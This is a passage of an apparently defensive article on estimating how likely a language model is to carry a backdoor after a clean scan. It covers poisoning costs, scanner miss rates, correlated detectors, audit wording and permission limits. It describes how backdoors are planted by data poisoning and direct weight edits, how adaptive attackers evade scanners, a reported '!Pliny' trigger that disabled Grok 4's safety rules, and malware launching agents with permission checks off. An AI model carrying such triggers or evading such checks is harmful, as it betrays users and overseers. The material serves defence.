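| *Canary*, all dangerous templates | About 185,000 | 24 suspicious | 130 | Not examined |
| Hodgkinson, templates | 156,838 | 0 | 0 | Not examined |

The publicly known backdoors in model weights come from researchers who announced them. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* presents BadSeek, a coding model that its maker trained to insert backdoors into some of the code it writes. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada fine-tuned a hidden behaviour into five open-weight models. AISLE, which published Mada's article, claims that such tampering "has already happened in the wild". Such a claim should raise a buyer's estimate only if the case behind it meets the three conditions above. Help Net Security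 reports that Microsoft has not observed attackers using its Lazarus technique, but Lazarus is only one way of editing weights.

A model can also pick up something like a trigger by accident. Users of xAI's Grok 4 reportedly found that typing "!Pliny" switched off its safety rules. My Privacy Blog's *Three clues your LLM may be poisoned* attributes this to the many jailbreak prompts on X that ended up in the training data. The source is weak, and nobody seems to have planned the effect. But if the explanation is right, strangers' public posts created a working trigger in a major commercial model, and the trigger survived any later safety training.

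### How hard the attack is

The easiest way to tamper with a model is to publish poisoned text and wait for a developer to collect it. The best evidence on how much text this takes is an experiment by Souly and colleagues, in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size and 100 were too few. The team trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data, they tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, with three random seeds for each.

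Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a finished model, the team added the trigger to 300 prompts and measured the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably garbled output. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

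The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Getting 250 documents into a training set doesn't look difficult. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27 per cent of one common training dataset. But they say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack, and they didn't test whether a backdoor survives a realistic version of the further training that developers do before releasing a model. In one of their experiments, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and more training on clean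 text slowly weakened the effect.

Reese and colleagues describe earlier work that did include the later training. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the original data still had measurable effects after that training for three of four kinds of attack, and 0.001 per cent was enough for simple attacks that disrupt the output. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.001 per cent is 2.6 million tokens, about six times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. An attacker might therefore need more text than those 250 documents, though still not a great deal.

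Someone who has the model files can work faster. The demonstration with ten poisoned examples cost less than 100 dollars, and newer methods need no training. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI agents planted backdoors in models that read both images and text by changing as little as 0.0003 per cent of the weights. Each backdoor cost under 30 dollars.

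So the difficulty of the attack doesn't justify a low prior. A better reason is that criminals have had easier ways to make money. Malware that steals passwords makes money at once and works on almost any machine, while a backdoor in the weights makes money only if the victim gives the model access to something valuable and the trigger reaches the model. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, says the research warrants preparation but its framing "gets ahead of the evidence". That seems fair for a model that only summarises documents, but it is less reassuring for an agent that can run commands, especially since three of the five malicious repositories in November were aimed at agents.

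### Why the absence of known cases is limited evidence

Few people could discover a backdoor in a model's weights. The large scans above looked for malicious code and altered templates, not backdoors in weights. A company breached through insecure code may never suspect the model that wrote it, or may suspect it and not tell anyone. If 100 public models had backdoors and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming a confirmed case, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of having no confirmed cases.

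A null result can also go out of date quickly. Hodgkinson called template poisoning in GGUF files "plausible but currently unexploited" in early 2026, but attackers were using it by November.

A large scan of weights would be better evidence, but even that would leave a surprising amount of room. Imagine that an auditor draws 1,000 models at random, scans them with a detection rate of 50 per cent, and gets no alarm. If a share q of all models has a backdoor, each scan has a chance of q × 0.5 of catching one. The highest prevalence that would still produce no alarm at least 5 per cent of the time is:

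q_max = [1 − 0.05^(1/n)] / d

Here n is the number of models and d is the detection rate. For 1,000 models and a detection rate of 50 per cent, the result is about 0.6 per cent, which would be almost 20,000 backdoored models on a platform with 3.27 million repositories.

| Models scanned, no alarms | Detection rate | Prevalence could still be up to (95% limit) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 5.9% |
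| 1,000 | 10% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 0.34% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.06% |

The limit applies only to backdoors that the scanner catches half the time. If another 100 of the 1,000 models had backdoors triggered by a topic, a kind the scanner couldn't detect, the auditor would get the same result. The total prevalence would then be above 10 per cent, and more scans with the same tool wouldn't reveal this.

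Many uploads are also copies or close relatives of a few original models, so 1,000 repositories might provide only as much information as a few dozen independent ones. A real scanner with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent would also flag about 50 clean models. The auditor would have to investigate each one before reporting no backdoors, and any mistake in doing so would lower the real detection rate.

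Even an exact rate for the whole platform wouldn't give a buyer the probability that a particular model was tampered with. At least four of the five malicious repositories in November had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names and advertised a model with its refusals removed. The rate must be well above 22 per million among such uploads and well below it among official releases from well-known developers. The platform's rate doesn't cover a model that a supplier builds for a single customer.

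### Building an estimate

There is no established method for forming this prior. A reasonable one is to divide the ways a backdoor could have got in into three routes, and estimate each separately. The supplier or one of its employees could have planted it, someone could have altered the files later, or the training data could have contained poison. If the routes are independent, the prior is:

p = 1 − (1 − p_supplier) × (1 − p_alteration) × (1 − p_data)

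When all three numbers are small, adding them gives nearly the same answer. Each number is the chance that someone tries to tamper with the model, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds and reaches the buyer's copy.

Whether someone tries to tamper with a model depends on their motive and on the buyer's value as a target. A well-known supplier with many customers has much more to lose than one that appeared last month under an untraceable name. The buyer's value depends on what an attacker could gain by controlling the model's output. An attacker might gain almost nothing from a shop that uses the model to write product descriptions, but could gain much more from a bank, a defence contractor or a company whose software runs on other people's machines, particularly if the attacker knows in advance who will receive the model.

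Whether a tampering attempt succeeds depends on the attacker's access to the training data, the training process or the stored files. It also depends on custody, the record of who has held the files since training, which is often poor. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* reports a count of more than 180,000 quantized models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and notes that third parties redistribute many of them.

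A model can also be tampered with on the platform that hosts it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* mentions that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026. Such a break-in doesn't prove that anyone altered a model, but an intruder who can replace a file on a platform may also be able to replace the hash displayed beside it. A hash or signature that comes directly from the developer is therefore better evidence that the file is the one the developer released.

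For a fine-tuned model, the buyer can also ask for the original model and compare the weights. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft advises that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons tend to involve large changes to a few weight vectors. The buyer should count this comparison either in the prior or as part of the scan, because including it in both would count the same evidence twice.

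### A popular model and a custom one

Suppose a medium-sized insurer wants to use a popular open-weight model from an established developer. It checks the files against the developer's signature and quantizes the model itself. In a second case, a company that makes industrial control software buys a custom coding agent from a supplier it found online. The supplier has no track record, won't say which model it started from, and knows who the customer is.

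The ranges below are judgements. No dataset supports them, and their main use is to make the reasoning open to criticism.

| Route | Popular model, verified files | Custom model, unknown supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier or employee planted it | 0.01 to 0.5% | 0.5 to 10% |
| Someone altered the files later | Under 0.001% | 0.2 to 3% |
| Poisoned training data | 0.01 to 0.5% | 0.1 to 2% |
| Any of these | 0.02 to 1% | 0.8 to 14% |

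For the popular model, the signature nearly rules out later alteration but doesn't protect against the other two routes. The first range starts so low because discovery would badly hurt the developer, though a single employee or a government might accept that risk for access to so many users. The range for poisoned data is wide because nobody knows how often people try to poison training data or how often a backdoor survives later training.

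The custom model is more likely to have been tampered with by every route. Most unknown suppliers are presumably small firms trying to earn a living, so the upper figure for tampering by the supplier or its staff is only 10 per cent. The range for later alteration comes from multiplying a 2 to 10 per cent chance that someone tries by a 10 to 30 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. The supplier may also have unknowingly started from a tampered copy of a public model. The figure for poisoned data has to cover both that model's training data and any data the supplier added.

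The buyer can revise some of these estimates before paying for a scan by asking the supplier to name the original model, provide the fine-tuning data and identify the people who did the work. If the supplier does all three, the upper end of 14 per cent might reasonably fall to 3 or 4 per cent. If it refuses all three without a good reason, the lower end should rise.

### How two careful people could differ

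One careful analyst might estimate a 0.02 per cent chance that the popular model was tampered with, while another might estimate 1 per cent, which is 50 times higher. The first might argue that thousands of researchers have examined the model and that the developer would be foolish to risk its business. The second could reply that those researchers mostly ran ordinary tests, which don't reveal a backdoor, and that popularity makes the model a more attractive target. Both arguments have merit, and no data exist that could settle the disagreement.

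The two analysts may also be counting different things. One who counts every deliberate trigger, including those a developer planted for fingerprinting, will get a higher number than one who counts only triggers that could harm this buyer. The second definition is more useful for a purchase, but the analysts should agree on a definition before comparing figures.

The prior also depends on which cases the model is compared with. Starting from the 22 malicious repositories per million tends to give a low prior, while starting from cases in which a supplier attacked its own customer gives a higher one. The malicious repositories are mostly the work of opportunists looking for any victim, whereas the supplier attacks were mostly aimed at a particular one. The insurer therefore has more reason to start from the repository rate, and the software company from the supplier attacks.

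It helps to write down an estimate for each route before anyone sees the scan result, because a clean result can tempt people to overstate how much they trusted the supplier beforehand. The buyer will also need the separate figures later, since the detection rate depends on the attacker. If two analysts still disagree after comparing their figures route by route, the buyer should keep both estimates and check whether they lead to the same decision.

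## Work out the probability that remains and decide what to do

After estimating how likely tampering was and how often the scanner would have caught it, the buyer can calculate the residual probability, which is the probability that the model has a backdoor despite the clean scan. The calculation is short, and the main difficulty is choosing a detection rate that fits the attacks the buyer is worried about.

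### The formula

If 1 per cent of models like the buyer's have a backdoor, then 1,000 out of every 100,000 do. A scanner with a detection rate of 87.8 per cent flags 878 of these and misses 122. If it never flags an untampered model, the other 99,000 pass as well. The buyer's model is therefore one of 99,122 that passed, of which 122 have a backdoor, so the residual probability that it has one is about 0.12 per cent.

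In general, let p be the prior probability, s the overall detection rate and c the chance that an untampered model passes, which is one minus the false alarm rate. The residual probability r is:

r = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c]

The numerator is the share of all models that have a backdoor and pass the scan, and the denominator is the share of all models that pass. If p is small and c is close to 1, r is roughly the prior multiplied by the miss rate.

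The inputs above are illustrative. The 1 per cent prior is the top of the range suggested earlier for a popular model with verified files, and 0.878 is the rate that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured on their insult models.

Setting c to 1 makes the scan look better, but usually only slightly. Even with a false alarm rate of about 21 per cent, the highest compatible with Bullwinkel and colleagues' test, r rises only from 0.12 to 0.16 per cent.

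The false alarm rate can also be wrong for the buyer's kind of model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the published false alarm rate for a weight-based scanner was measured with only one training recipe. When the test set included clean models trained at a quarter of the learning rate, the scanner flagged two of the six clean models. Rescaling the weight changes before comparing them removed both false alarms, and the scanner still caught every backdoored model in that run. A false alarm rate of one third would be a serious nuisance for an auditor, but it would raise r only to 0.18 per cent for a buyer with a clean result.

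False alarms matter more when the detection rate is low. If the scanner flags 5 per cent of backdoored models and 5 per cent of untampered ones, r equals p.

### Averaging over attacks and attackers

The rate of 0.878 covers only one trigger and one behaviour, so s in the formula should be an average over the plausible attack families, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose that half of the plausible attacks belong to a family that the scanner detects 87.8 per cent of the time. A quarter belong to one that it detects 30 per cent of the time, and a quarter to one that it never detects. Then:

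s = 0.5 × 0.878 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.514

With a prior of 1 per cent, r is now 0.49 per cent. That is four times as high as before, although the scanner and its result are the same.

Now suppose that 60 per cent of attackers also adapt to the scanner, and that it catches them only 5 per cent of the time:

s = 0.4 × 0.514 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.236

The residual probability rises to 0.77 per cent, so the clean scan has removed less than a quarter of the original 1 per cent.

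| Assumption about the attacks | s | r if p is 1% | r if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are like the insult backdoor | 0.878 | 0.12% | 1.3% |
| Three families, as above | 0.514 | 0.49% | 5.1% |
| Three families, and 60% of attackers adapt | 0.236 | 0.77% | 7.8% |

All of these inputs except 0.878 are invented. For the custom coding agent from an unknown supplier, 60 per cent is plausible because the supplier, who can adapt, accounted for about two thirds of the upper estimates. A lower share makes sense for the popular model because about half of its estimate came from poisoned training data.

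The choice of row changes r by a factor of about six. Sampling error in the 0.878 rate has a slightly smaller effect. With a prior of 1 per cent, the confidence interval for that rate gives an r between 0.05 and 0.25 per cent.

### How far a clean result can lower the odds

The limits of a scan are easier to see with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A prior of 1 per cent is odds of 1 to 99. Dividing r by 1 − r in the formula gives:

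r / (1 − r) = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − s) / c]

So with c at 1, a clean result multiplies the odds by the miss rate, 1 − s. Let w be the scanner's coverage. Even if the scanner caught every backdoor in the families it covers, it would still miss all the others, so s can't be higher than w and the miss rate can't be lower than 1 − w. A clean result therefore lowers the odds by at most a factor of:

1 / (1 − w)

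The limit is 2 at 50 per cent coverage, 4 at 75 per cent and 10 at 90 per cent. False alarms lower it.

Coverage in the three-family example is 75 per cent. With a prior of 10 per cent, even perfect detection of the two families the scanner can detect would not bring r below 2.7 per cent. The scan in the example lowers the odds by a factor of about 2.1.

The following table shows which backdoors make up the remaining probability in that example:

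| Family | Share of attacks before the scan | Share that the scan misses | Share of the remaining probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected 87.8% of the time | 50% | 12.2% | 13% |
| Detected 30% of the time | 25% | 70% | 36% |
| Never detected | 25% | 100% | 51% |

About half of the remaining probability comes from the family that the scanner never detects. With a prior of 1 per cent, detecting every backdoor in the first family would lower r from 0.49 to 0.43 per cent, while a method that caught half of the undetected family and nothing else would lower it to 0.36 per cent. In the example with adaptive attackers, those attackers account for about three quarters of the remaining probability, so it matters even more whether they could have run the scanner.

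### Why two clean scans count for less than they seem to

A buyer might order a second scan from a different auditor and reject the model if either scanner flags it. If each scanner misses 12.2 per cent of backdoored models, as many as 12.2 per cent could still get past both, because the scanners might miss exactly the same models and the second scan would then add nothing. Multiplying the two miss rates gives 1.5 per cent, but that figure is right only if the scanners' misses are independent.

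Doctors have the same problem when they combine tests for a disease. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, explain that multiplying is correct only if the tests are independent among people who have the disease, which they call a strong assumption. The general result depends on the correlation ρ between the two tests in that group. For two scanners with miss rates m₁ and m₂, the share of backdoored models that both miss is:

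m₁m₂ + ρ × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

If two scanners each miss 12.2 per cent of backdoored models and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss the same 6.8 per cent of backdoored models. The second scanner catches 88 per cent of backdoored models overall, but only 44 per cent of those the first one missed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same drop in a second test's detection rate among cases that were negative on the first test.

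Scanners that share an assumption are likely to make somewhat correlated errors. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, which deals with tests on animals, notes that tests built on similar principles tend to make the same wrong decisions more often.

Differences between attack families are enough to correlate the misses. Take two scanners that both have the three detection rates in the example, and suppose their misses are independent within each family. Multiplying the overall miss rates gives 0.486 × 0.486, or 24 per cent. The correct figure is:

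0.5 × 0.122² + 0.25 × 0.70² + 0.25 × 1² = 0.38

A very different second scanner can be more useful even if its overall detection rate is lower. Suppose it catches 60 per cent of the family that the first scanner never detects, and nothing else. It then detects only 15 per cent of backdoored models, but the share that gets past both scanners falls to 34 per cent.

Real scanners also seem to find some model families harder than others. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' comparison, both their own scanner and BAIT did best on Phi-4-mini and worst on the small Qwen model. Across the three families on which both scanners finished, multiplying their overall miss rates suggests that both would miss about 3 per cent of the models. Multiplying the miss rates within each family and then combining the results gives about 5 per cent. The second estimate still assumes that the scanners' misses are independent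 within each family, which readers can't check because the paper doesn't list BAIT's result for each model.

### What TrojAI found when it combined detectors

Reese and colleagues describe how the evaluators in the TrojAI programme tried combining detectors from its first nine rounds. The evaluators trained two kinds of statistical model to combine the better detectors' recorded scores into one. They trained these on the scores from each round's test models, then tried them on the models held in reserve.

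On the test models, a combination of detectors beat every individual detector in all nine rounds, which isn't surprising because the combinations had been fitted to those models. On the reserved models, a combination came first in only five rounds. In two of the other four, one of the combinations scored worse than a detector that always outputs 0.5. The evaluators suspect overfitting, made worse by detectors that made the same errors.

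A second experiment worked better. It used random forests, which average the verdicts of many decision trees, and compared detectors from several teams with detectors from one team. These are the cross-entropy scores on the reserved models, where lower is better:

| Detectors used | Image round, late 2020 | Sentiment round, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.293 | 0.296 |
| All from the weakest team | 0.380 | 0.329 |
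| All from the strongest team | 0.233 | 0.280 |
| A small selection from several teams | 0.149 | 0.218 |
| All from every team | 0.148 | 0.203 |

In the image round, five detectors chosen from three teams did as well as all 17, so most of the benefit came from variety. The method of combining detectors also matters. In the sentiment round, the two statistical models from the first experiment had done worse than the best single detector, apparently with the same seven detectors.

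These results support buying a scanner from a different team, but they don't show how often two scanners miss the same backdoor, because cross-entropy measures how good the scores are on clean and backdoored models together. The evaluators also had hundreds of labelled models for learning how to combine the scores, while an auditor usually has only a few planted controls.

Reese and colleagues also report that detectors' scores were strongly correlated, with average correlations of 0.68 to 0.87 depending on the round and the set of models. These figures overstate how much the detectors' misses overlap, because two good detectors agree mostly when both are right. If half the models have backdoors and two scanners each judge 90 per cent of models correctly, their verdicts have a correlation of 0.64 even if their errors are independent. The buyer needs the correlation among backdoored models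 only.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* compared the misses of two scanners on 30 backdoored adapters and four clean ones, all for the same small language model. One scanner ran a list of phrases and checked for changes in the answers, while the other used a single statistic of the weights. When the list contained nothing similar to the trigger, the first scanner missed six backdoored adapters, and the second caught all six. Yet with a somewhat more favourable list, the two scanners' scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 across the whole set.

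That is about as good as a combination can get, but it may be fragile. The threshold for the weight statistic was based on four clean adapters, and some of the six exceeded it only narrowly. On a seven-billion-parameter model in the same study, the statistic's ROC-AUC fell from 1 to 0.65. A buyer with an adapter for that larger model would have had much less protection from the second scanner.

An auditor can check how much a second scanner adds by running both scanners on the same planted controls and counting the ones that both miss. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the joint miss rate is at most 1.5 per cent takes about 200 controls with no joint misses, and few auditors have the resources for that many. With 20 controls and no joint misses, the rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. Without such a test, the cautious assumption is that a similar second scanner adds nothing.

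### From probability to decision

Whether a residual probability of 0.49 per cent is acceptable depends on what a backdoor could do. Let H be the average loss if the model has a backdoor, allowing for the chance that nobody ever uses the trigger. The expected loss is then r × H, where r is the residual probability. The buyer can compare this with B, the benefit of using this model over the next best option. On average, the buyer gains by using the model if r is below B / H.

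Suppose a shop uses a model to write product descriptions. The model saves it 10,000 dollars, and a backdoor would cost it 5,000 dollars, mostly in embarrassment and rewriting. If r is 7.8 per cent, the expected loss is about 390 dollars. Even if the model definitely had a backdoor, the shop would lose less than the model saves it. The shop may have other reasons to refuse a model it knows is backdoored, but on cost alone no scan result could change its decision, so it needn't pay for a scan.

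If the company that makes industrial control software gives its coding agent the credentials for publishing updates to customers, a backdoor might cost it 20 million dollars on average. The agent saves 300,000 dollars, so the highest acceptable r is 1.5 per cent. The agent is worth using if r is 0.49 per cent, which gives an expected loss of about 98,000 dollars, but not if r is 7.8 per cent, which gives an expected loss of about 1.6 million dollars.

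This also shows when a disagreement about the prior matters. With an s of 0.514, the two analysts who put the popular model's prior at 0.02 and 1 per cent would get residual probabilities of 0.01 and 0.49 per cent. Both are below the 1.5 per cent limit, so they can recommend the model even for the coding agent's job without agreeing on the prior. For the custom model, the priors ranged from 0.8 to 14 per cent, which gives an r of 0.6 to 11 per cent with an s of 0.236. The limit falls within that range, so finding out more about the supplier could change the decision.

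Averages can mislead when the possible loss is very large. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost 20 million dollars should be more careful than this calculation suggests. The factories that run its software also bear part of the harm without getting any of the savings. In such cases it makes sense to first set a maximum acceptable loss and reject any arrangement that could exceed it, however small r is.

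### Another scan, monitoring or fewer permissions

The buyer can lower the expected loss by reducing either r or H. The table compares some ways to do this for the coding agent, starting from a prior of 10 per cent and an s of 0.236. Its results are calculated from invented effects.

| Next step | r | H (millions of dollars) | Expected loss (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 7.8% | 20 | 1,570,000 |
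| A similar scanner that the attacker could also have run | 7.2% | 20 | 1,430,000 |
| A similar scanner published after the model's release | 4.5% | 20 | 910,000 |
| Monitoring that stops half of the harm | 7.8% | 10 | 780,000 |
| Evidence about the supplier that lowers the prior to 3% | 2.3% | 20 | 460,000 |
| Removing the agent's publishing credentials | 7.8% | 1 | 80,000 |

The rows for the two scanners assume that, within each attack family and type of attacker, their misses are independent of the first scanner's. This assumption favors the two scanners, but the one that the attacker could have tested against still helps little. Removing the credentials helps most here because it limits the damage from every backdoor, including those in families that no scanner covers.

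Several works on AI agents recommend such limits for reasons largely unrelated to backdoors. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) argues for giving an agent only narrowly defined capabilities, to limit the damage if someone manipulates the model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that permissions should end with the task, and that a person should approve actions that have serious effects and are hard to reverse.

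The buyer can also keep passwords and keys away from the model. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes a design in which the agent only names the service it wants to use, and separate software adds the key to the request. A backdoored agent then can't leak the key, but it could still misuse the service, so each request also needs to be checked. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) treats the language model as untrusted and leaves decisions about payments, email and infrastructure to fixed rules in ordinary code. It considers attackers who control the text a model reads, not its weights, but a rule that refuses payments to unknown accounts works the same way whether a malicious email or a backdoor prompted the payment.

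Limiting a model's permissions is useful even if the remaining probability of a backdoor is zero. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how malware in the software package Nx collected credentials from developers' computers in August 2025. The malware also looked for installed command-line agents, including Claude and Gemini, and tried to start them with their permission checks turned off to help find sensitive files. The models had no backdoor, so a perfect scan would have made no difference, but tighter isolation could have limited the damage.

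Restricting an agent also costs money. If the coding agent can't publish updates, an employee has to do it, and part of the 300,000 dollars in savings is lost. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that agents typically have access to all their tools, even those the task doesn't need. Choosing the right permissions is difficult because a language model can do so many things, and the person giving it a task may know little about security. The choice should be easier for an agent with one narrow job than for a general assistant.

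Monitoring is most useful when the agent needs its permissions and the buyer can stop an action before it takes effect. But a monitor's detection rate varies between attacks. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, two older detectors exceeded a ROC-AUC of 0.94 on a simple trigger that the model had learned well, but performed close to chance on a harder backdoor. The backdoors that remain after a clean scan are probably harder to detect than average, so a monitor may stop fewer of them than its published rate suggests. Staff may also start ignoring alarms if too many are false. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of inputs would raise 100 false alarms a day on a system that handles 10,000 daily requests.

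Another scan is the better purchase when the model's ordinary output can do the harm. Removing credentials doesn't help against slanted financial advice, and it helps only partly against insecure code that a reviewer approves. The new scan should cover a family that the first one missed, or use a method that the attacker couldn't have tested against. In the three-family example with a prior of 1 per cent, a method that catches half of the undetected family lowers r by about 0.12 percentage points. If H is 20 million dollars, that reduction is worth about 25,000 dollars, which is roughly the most the buyer should pay for the scan.

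## State the remaining risk in the audit report

A buyer can work out the remaining probability of a backdoor only if the auditor reports the information needed to calculate it. A verdict of "passed" or "certified" doesn't provide that information, and "certified" also suggests that the buyer doesn't need it. Accountants and security evaluators have long had to word favourable results without promising too much. Auditors of AI models can borrow a good deal from them, although none of their solutions fits backdoors completely.

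### Reasonable and limited assurance

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board writes standards for accountants. Its *International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers checks on things other than past financial statements, such as a company's sustainability report, and distinguishes two strengths of conclusion.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then concludes that the information is right in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a greater risk, and concludes only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the information is materially wrong. The auditor must also tell readers in the report that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. Even reasonable assurance isn't absolute,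 partly because auditors test selectively and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

Using the negative wording, an auditor would report a clean scan as "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the model has a backdoor." An auditor whose scanner can't detect anything could truthfully write the same sentence. A false figure in a company's accounts often conflicts with an invoice or a bank statement, so an accountant has a fair chance of coming across it. But a backdoor may leave no evidence that an auditor could find without the right scanner.

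The IAASB requires even limited assurance to raise readers' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". A clean scan doesn't meet that standard if the supplier kept making new versions of the model until one passed the same scanner.

Calling the assurance "limited" doesn't solve the problem either. Under the standard, a subject that is unsuitable for reasonable assurance, for example because nobody can measure it consistently, is also unsuitable for limited assurance. Whether a model has any backdoor at all is probably unsuitable for both at present. A more promising subject is whether the model has a backdoor like those the auditor planted in copies of it. The standard allows separate conclusions on separate aspects, so an auditor could give limited assurance about backdoors triggered by fixed phrases and no assurance about those triggered by topics.

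### Findings without an opinion

The IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020) describes a more modest service called agreed-upon procedures. The client and the practitioner agree on exactly what the practitioner will do, such as watching a company destroy counterfeit goods. The practitioner then reports the findings without giving an opinion, and readers draw their own conclusions. Each finding must be a fact that another practitioner would also reach by following the same procedure. The report must state that further procedures might have revealed other matters.

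Much of a scan report fits this format. "The highest score was 0.21 and the threshold was 0.5" and "the scanner flagged 19 of 20 planted controls" are both findings. A second auditor with the same files, settings and random seeds should get nearly the same numbers. The standard also lists terms that may mislead readers, including "we certify" and "we have ensured".

However, the practitioner takes no position on whether the procedures are appropriate. The client has to acknowledge that they are, and few buyers can judge whether 0.5 is a sensible threshold. If the supplier is the client, it may propose procedures that it knows its model will pass. The IAASB tells practitioners to refuse work if they know that the procedures don't suit its purpose, and it lists procedures chosen to bias readers as a warning sign. But the practitioner may not know what the supplier has already tried. The buyer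 should therefore ask for the practitioner's opinion on which relevant attacks the procedures would miss, although the standard doesn't call for one.

### Inherent, control and detection risk

Auditors commonly divide the risk of a wrong conclusion into three parts, which the IAASB's 2013 standard describes. Inherent risk is how prone the information is to error before anyone applies safeguards. Control risk is the risk that the organisation's safeguards fail to prevent or correct the error, and detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures miss it. Auditors often multiply the three to get the overall risk.

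For a backdoor, inherent risk corresponds to the chance that someone tries to plant one, and control risk to the chance that the attempt gets past the supplier's safeguards. Multiplied together, they give the prior probability. Detection risk is the scanner's miss rate. The chance that a model has a backdoor and still passes the scan is then:

inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

If the three figures are 5, 20 and 48.6 per cent, their product is 0.49 per cent, which matches the residual probability in the example with three attack families.

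The comparison with financial auditing is imperfect. An accountant can lower detection risk by checking more invoices, but running the same scanner for longer mostly improves the chance of finding backdoors that the scanner could already detect. It won't find backdoors outside the scanner's coverage.

Multiplying the three risks also treats detection risk as unrelated to the other two. But a supplier that wants to plant a backdoor is well placed to test it against the scanner, so detection risk is highest where inherent risk is highest. Managers who falsify accounts also try to fool their auditors, but they can't run the audit repeatedly in advance and submit whichever version of the accounts passes.

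The IAASB treats the weighing of these risks as a matter of judgement and considers the level of assurance not ordinarily quantifiable. An accountant can hardly put 20 false invoices into a client's books to see how many a colleague finds, but an auditor with a copy of the model can plant backdoors in it and count how many the scan finds.

### How strong an attacker the result covers

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Its evaluators rate attacks by "attack potential", which reflects the effort and skill an attack needs. *Scheme Note 22* (2020), from Sweden's IT security certification body, CSEC, lists five categories: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High. An evaluation at level AVA_VAN.2 gives assurance that the product resists attackers with Basic potential. The evaluator also reports remaining weaknesses that an Enhanced-Basic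 attacker could exploit, but doesn't consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more.

A buyer who knows the level therefore knows which attackers the evaluation covered. A scan report can copy this by naming the strongest attacker in the auditor's tests:

- an attacker who doesn't know the scanner
- one who knows the method but not the auditor's private prompts and seeds
- one who can run the scanner as often as it likes

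The report should also cover attackers who know more about the scanner than those it was tested against. If a detection rate of 95 per cent holds for attackers who don't know the scanner, the auditor should add what it knows about attackers who do, even if it can only say that nobody has measured the rate for them.

The categories don't transfer well to backdoors. In the EU's version of the scheme, the European Commission (2025) defines the levels by the work done to determine how well a product resists exploitation in its operational environment. An attacker who plants a backdoor does the difficult work before the evaluation begins, and exploiting it may then take a single typed phrase.

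The auditor has to report the attacker's strength and the attack family separately, because a scanner that catches a carefully hidden phrase trigger may miss a topic trigger that a beginner made in an afternoon. An attack potential rating alone would be misleading here, since it implies that a product that resists strong attackers should also resist weak ones.

### Assurance levels for AI audits

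Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. For each one, they give an example of a conclusion and list what the audit could still miss:

| Level | Typical work | Example of a conclusion | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks, mostly through an API | In three weeks, the auditor found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Any intentional concealment |
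| 2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, interviews and partial access to the systems | The auditor reproduced the company's own evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Sophisticated fraud and undisclosed training runs |
| 3, high | Years, with full access to models and training data | Computing records show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
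| 4, very high | Continuous checks, including hardware, by several independent teams | Hardware and cryptographic records confirm compliance, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

The audit report has to state its scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the level of assurance, and the conclusion, with any reservations and the reasoning behind it. The conclusion also needs explicit conditions, such as the model version and safety settings to which it applies. Another auditor with the same access should be able to reproduce the key steps. In January 2026, only the lowest level of assurance was considered achievable straight away.

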